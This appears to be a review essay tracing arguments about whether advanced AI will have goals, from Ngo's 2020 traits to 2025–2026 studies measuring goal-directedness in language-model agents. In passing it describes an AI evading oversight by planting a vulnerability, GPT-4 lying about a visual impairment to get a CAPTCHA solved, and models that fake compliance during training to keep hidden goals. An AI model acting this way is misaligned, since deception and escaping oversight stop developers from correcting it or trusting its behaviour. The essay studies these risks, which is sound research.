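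The reader also suspected that an AI would need common sense to recognise these limits, and that relying on common sense would assume the AI was already aligned. Ngo answered that it may be very hard to train an AI without common sense, since common sense is useful in general and an AI trained to follow instructions will do well only if it understands what people mean. That is plausible, but an AI could understand what people mean without wanting it. Ngo's main worry in the essays was that AGIs would understand what people want and "just not care". An AI could know that its owner meant one ordinary cup of coffee and still want to be as certain as possible of getting it.

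Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad name for the property he meant, which depends on how the agent thinks about the goal as well as on the goal itself. He now described large-scale goals as having a mental "ignore context" tag attached. Another commenter thought that goals didn't explain the difference between a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis by thinking and one that first converts the galaxy into a supercomputer. Both have the same goal, but the commenter called the second more agentic, since it is aware of itself and considers larger and more varied plans.

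This fits Ngo's list of traits, where scale describes how an agent chooses between plans, but it fits less well with his argument about power, which required large final goals. Given the concession, even a modest goal can be dangerous if the agent pursues it without the usual limits. The Riemann and paperclip examples are therefore possible on Ngo's account, and how likely they are depends on whether training leaves those limits in place.

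One commenter was also unsure how scale works as a matter of degree. Ngo's definition requires an agent's choice to be "sensitive" to distant effects, and the commenter asked whether this meant valuing long plans more, not discounting the future, or caring equally about near and far. Ngo replied that he meant only that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes change what the agent does now. Even an agent that discounts the future heavily can meet this requirement. If it values each year 10% less than the year before, it gives an outcome fifty years away about 0.5% of the weight of the same outcome today (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), but a large enough difference in that outcome would still affect its choice. The commenter pointed out that an agent that once puts the long term first is very different from one that focuses on it. Ngo did not say in his reply how much of this sensitivity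 an AI needs before it becomes dangerous.

### Defining agency by behaviour or by mechanism

Adam Gleave, also an AI safety researcher, used a lookup table to argue against cognitive definitions of agency. A lookup table pairs every possible situation with an action. If someone filled one in with the actions a power-seeking planner would take, a machine that followed the table would be just as dangerous as the planner, even though it would do no planning.

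This is a good objection to the idea that inner workings matter for their own sake. It matters less for predicting what real machines will do, because nobody could build such a table. If an agent can make ten different observations at each step, a table that covers every sequence of a hundred steps needs 10¹⁰⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Something would also have to work out what to write in each row. A real system has to produce its actions from something much smaller, and how it does this affects what it will do in untested situations, which is a reason to look inside it, as Ngo wanted to.

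In the comments on *AGI safety from first principles*, one commenter defended Dennett's intentional stance, a behavioural approach. Ngo had objected that an observer must already know roughly which goals to expect. The commenter replied that goals have a special structure (for example, they can be described briefly), so there are not very many to consider. But they admitted that the stance can't be used to compute how goal-directed a system is. Another commenter said that their own mathematical definition formalised the stance without counting every behaviour as goal-directed.

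Later researchers found ways to calculate something like this. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behavior. Roughly, they measure how much better an observer can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it imperfectly pursues some utility function than by assuming that all its options are equally likely. If an agent choosing between two doors always takes the one that leads to food, assuming that it wants food raises the observer's accuracy from 50% to almost 100%. The observer can test a single utility function or a class of them. Since the measure depends on the agent's behavior, Gleave's table and the planner it imitates would get the same score.

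*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes the cognitive approach. It proposes intervening on a system to test whether it stores information about a goal and keeps that information stable, or only appears to have a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither the behavioural nor the cognitive approach is objective. Behavioural measures depend on a prior definition of goals and agents, while mechanistic measures depend on how researchers interpret a system's internal states. Both also assume that someone can list the possible goals in advance. On this view, which is close to what Ngo took from Dennett, a measurement of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

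### An optimiser in disguise

The commenter who defended Dennett also thought that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together made "an optimizer in disguise". A system with these traits considers plans and picks the one with the best outcome, so it still needs an objective to judge outcomes by. Ngo had criticised Hubinger and colleagues' definition for relying on an explicitly represented objective. According to the commenter, Ngo's own list used essentially the same idea but made the difficulty harder to notice.

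Ngo replied that his definition relied more on the system representing the value of its choices than on it representing an objective, but admitted that he did not know how much of an improvement this was. The improvement seems small, because it is no clearer how to find the value of a choice inside a brain or a neural network than how to find an objective. Another advantage of the list is that gradient descent and the bitcoin miner both score low on it. The commenter did not object to flexibility, which they compared to psychologists' distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour.

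They did question some of the other traits. They argued that an AI that considers only a restricted range of plans could still be goal-directed, and that the restriction would mainly make it harder for the AI to carry out a deceptive plan. They also doubted that an agent must keep one goal forever to be coherent. Ngo replied that no single trait is decisive, and that a system counts as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of them. He said that an agent does not need to keep a goal forever, but does need to keep it for "more than a few minutes". He added that people often restrict their plans to things they have seen others do, and that this makes them less goal-directed.

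The last disagreement was about whether goals are utility functions. The commenter suggested that Ngo's goals might be utility functions that ignore any difference the agent's own concepts do not capture, much as Wei Dai had proposed ignoring differences that would not matter to any optimisation process. Ngo thought this might work in some cases, but he wanted to allow for goals that consist of following rules, and he warned that talk of utility functions gives "an illusion of mathematical transparency". The commenter then proposed temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, which can express both "eventually reach one of these states" and "never enter this state", the second of which looks like a rule. They acknowledged that such statements cannot express a preference for one acceptable state over another, and that they refer to states of the world, whereas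 an agent has only its own simplified picture of those states.

They also noticed a tension in Ngo's position. He had rejected the intentional stance partly because nobody can assume that a neural network will have humanlike goals, but he now guessed that an AI's goals would resemble high-level human thought. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because his guess was only tentative. But if the guess is right, an observer has some idea of which goals to look for, which weakens Ngo's objection to Dennett.

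## 2021 to 2026: later arguments and the evidence from AI agents

By the end of 2020, Ngo and Shah had both stopped treating coherence as a reason to expect AI to have goals. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought they had conceded too much.

### Grace's argument from coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but argues that coherence arguments can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling anything else out. She also thinks that what goes on inside the agent matters. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a robot's twitching, but if the robot has preferences and the twitching frustrates them, it has a reason to change. Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is chatting, while the other can't agree whether to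 climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

Her more realistic example is an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner would now pay $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and merely weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to correct the weights. Its developers have a similar reason, and a more consistent rival would have an advantage over it.

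Grace expects such corrections to make a system more goal-directed. A machine that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed exchange rate, such as twelve, and is much less likely to end up wanting a particular sequence of trades for its own sake. With a fixed rate it wastes less, so it more effectively pursues whatever it already wanted. She does not conclude that advanced AI will have goals, because nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. That pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not affect a system that has no preferences.

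In the comments under Grace's post, Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different claim. He thought the argument worked for agents that already care about fairly simple things. He denied only that intelligence by itself shows that an agent cares about anything, and he found it "at best questionable" whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did. Grace then distinguished systems that weakly have goals, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, from systems that strongly have goals and pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence gives weak goals some unknown amount of push towards becoming strong ones. Like Ngo's point about AIs that modify themselves, this concerns how far agency might grow once a system has some. It doesn't explain how a system gets weak goals in the first place, which Shah considered one of the weaker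 steps in the case for AI risk.

Ngo had a more basic objection to the claim that weak goals tend to become strong ones. He found it unclear rather than false, because nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. Grace's argument needs preferences that exist apart from behaviour, but when she tried to define a preference in a footnote, she referred to what the agent tends to do. An observer would still have to infer preferences from behaviour, so Shah's construction would apply again.

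Ngo compared expected utility to health points in computer games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about such games, such as that having more points is always good, but a doctor would learn very little about human health from them. Kokotajlo replied that a sound points system would greatly help in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but he worried that anyone who designed an artificial liver to maximize its health points would lose sight of cells and metabolism. He thought understanding a machine's goals would similarly require studying its concepts, instincts and desires.

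The gap that Ngo described remains. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power because it is useful still assume that these systems are well modelled as optimising goals.

### Ngo's later accounts of goals

Ngo returned to the six traits in 2022, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for AXRP in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Filan described the traits as "sliders", any of which might be set low in a given system, and asked how this fitted with Yudkowsky's view that there is one natural way to shape the world coherently.

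Ngo's answer was closer to Yudkowsky's view than his essays had been. In 2020 he had defined intelligence as the ability to do well on many tasks and had treated agency as something training must select for. He now said that working out intermediate steps and achieving them was "very core to the concept of general intelligence". An obedient AI would therefore have to look for useful intermediate steps in general, but make an exception for persuading or manipulating its users. It would need another exception for its own goals, because people want an AI to generalise freely about the world without turning a small goal into a large one. Ngo thought both exceptions would become less natural as intelligence increased.

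Ngo disagreed with Yudkowsky about how soon this would matter. He thought that trying to understand the first AGIs by reasoning about perfectly rational agents was like designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light. Evolution made humans good at gathering resources and fighting, but did not specialise them for mathematical research. Ngo hoped that AI would surpass people at research before it surpassed them at seeking power. He also pointed out that breeding, in an abstract sense, rewards dogs for taking over the world, but has not pushed their motives in that direction.

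Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, replaced the list of traits with terms closer to machine learning. They define a trained network as planning towards internally-represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This combines planning with consequentialism, and "consistently" partly captures coherence. A goal is broadly scoped if it applies to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations, which covers scale and part of flexibility. Self-awareness became situational awareness, the skill of applying knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing what to do.

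The new terms are easier to test, but broad scope is not quite the same as scale. OpenAI trained its model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. Ngo and his co-authors take this as a sign that the model learned a general concept of obedience. Such a goal is broad because it applies in many situations, but it gives a model no obvious reason to seek power.

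The paper does add an argument that training might remove the limits on a goal. Training may favour goals that a network can represent simply, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". If so, the contextual limits in Ngo's replies about the Riemann hypothesis and the cup of coffee would be less reliable than he had suggested. But the argument assumes that the limit is an extra clause added to the goal. Ngo's idea in 2020 was that the limit is already part of how an agent thinks about a task, in which case removing it might not make anything simpler.

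The three researchers argued that internally-represented goals would become much more common in networks, because planning makes good use of limited data and developers would build systems that could plan. They did not claim that the networks of the time had such goals.

### Shah's view in 2025

Shah went on to lead work on Google DeepMind's plans for AGI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They call an AI misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a biased program for judging loan applications. A system can therefore be misaligned without having any large-scale goal. But they distinguish models with short-horizon goals, whose faults are easier to find and correct, from models with long-horizon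 goals, which could do severe harm.

In one hypothetical case, developers reward a coding system for the number of its changes that are deployed. The system learns the goal of getting its changes deployed, which differs from writing good code. Once the developers trust it and supervise it less, it adds a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without oversight. This closely resembles Ngo's route from training on small tasks to a larger goal. The case illustrates what might happen but is not evidence of how likely it is.

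Shah and his colleagues propose that developers try to train models that do not pursue such goals, and also monitor the models and restrict their access in case the training fails. This is consistent with Shah's view since 2019 that goal-directed AI is likely enough to prepare for, even though no theorem guarantees it.

### How hard models try

In the same month, Shah was one of seven authors of an attempt to measure goal-directedness in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They objected that earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues', did not separate this from ability. A weak model may fail while doing its best, and a strong one may succeed without trying very hard. Their measure compares a model's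 average score with the score it could get by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (attainable score − random score)

For example, suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers actually average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

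The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to find the two tallest blocks using noisy measurements and stack them. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build those towers, and a fourth combined all of these steps. The researchers estimated the attainable score by testing each skill separately and simulating what a model with those skills would achieve.

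Most models did not use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so an 8 cm block might appear 0.8 cm too tall or too short, and averaging four measurements would halve the typical error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a lasting property of each model.

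The measure applies only to the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might have stopped measuring early because of that training, and its low score would then reflect a conflict between two aims. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The tests were run in March and April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

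### Mathematics before agentic AGI

In 2020, Ngo wrote in the comments on his draft that it would be surprising if a language model became good at code and mathematics before there was an agentic AGI. This expectation can be checked against later events.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several proof-checkers by the next day.

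It is harder to tell whether this came before agentic AGI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search. He started in a simpler setting and moved to one where he thought two ideas could be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows great mathematical ability, but not how much of the planning the model could have done itself. If the model depended on a person to plan the work, events happened in the order that Ngo thought surprising.

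That would count against the remark more than against his essays, where he had argued that language models without the six traits might answer questions no human could. It would also fit the hope he expressed in 2022 that research ability would come before power-seeking.

### The six traits in AI agents

There is some direct evidence of *self-awareness*. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 about topics such as its architecture and training, and it answered 85% of the questions correctly. It also identified every news article too recent to be in its training data. But Ngo's trait also requires a system to understand how its behaviour affects the world. A model could answer all these questions correctly and still mistake a real computer network for a simulation.

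Researchers have looked for evidence of *planning* in a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, maps of simple mazes and asked it to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers also trained a second network to predict the model's moves from its internal activity. Using activity from just before the model chose its first move, they predicted that move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Using activity from before the model started to reason, they predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. The activity therefore contains some information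 about later moves, but it is unclear whether the model uses it, because simple changes to the activity did not reliably alter the model's behaviour.

The same mazes gave mixed evidence of *consequentialism*. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it sometimes acted out of habit instead of choosing actions by their outcomes, as people also do.

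An episode with an early version of GPT-4 points the other way. Ngo and colleagues recount that the model asked a person to help it solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the person it had a visual impairment. The model lied to get past the puzzle, and it could have done so without having a goal of its own.

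The block-stacking tests include a clear failure of *coherence*. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. This looks similar to Ngo's description of people as lacking coherence when their gut reactions conflict with their considered judgement. No study described here tests whether a model keeps the same goal over weeks or months.

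Agents have shown some *flexibility*. In one task set by Everitt and colleagues, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all of their ability. The researchers also made a tower collapse partway through building and recorded whether models tried again. Apart from the Gemini models, those that had scored higher on the main tasks were more likely to rebuild.

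None of these studies measures *scale*. The maze and block-tower tasks ended within about a hundred steps. Longer tasks would not necessarily measure it either, since an agent told to run a company for a year could do so without caring what happened afterwards. To find a large-scale goal of the system's own, researchers would need to see it repeatedly give up success at its assigned tasks for a distant outcome that nobody had asked it to consider.

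Even that test could miss the most dangerous case. Ngo and colleagues describe a model whose goal conflicts with what its training rewards. If the goal concerns only immediate results, the model pursues it straight away, and training changes it. If the goal is long-term, the model has a reason to do what training rewards until training ends, so that the goal survives. While doing so, it would behave just like a model without that goal. Telling the two apart would probably require finding the goal inside the network. In the network they studied, Arghal and colleagues could find only the rough position of a square in a maze.
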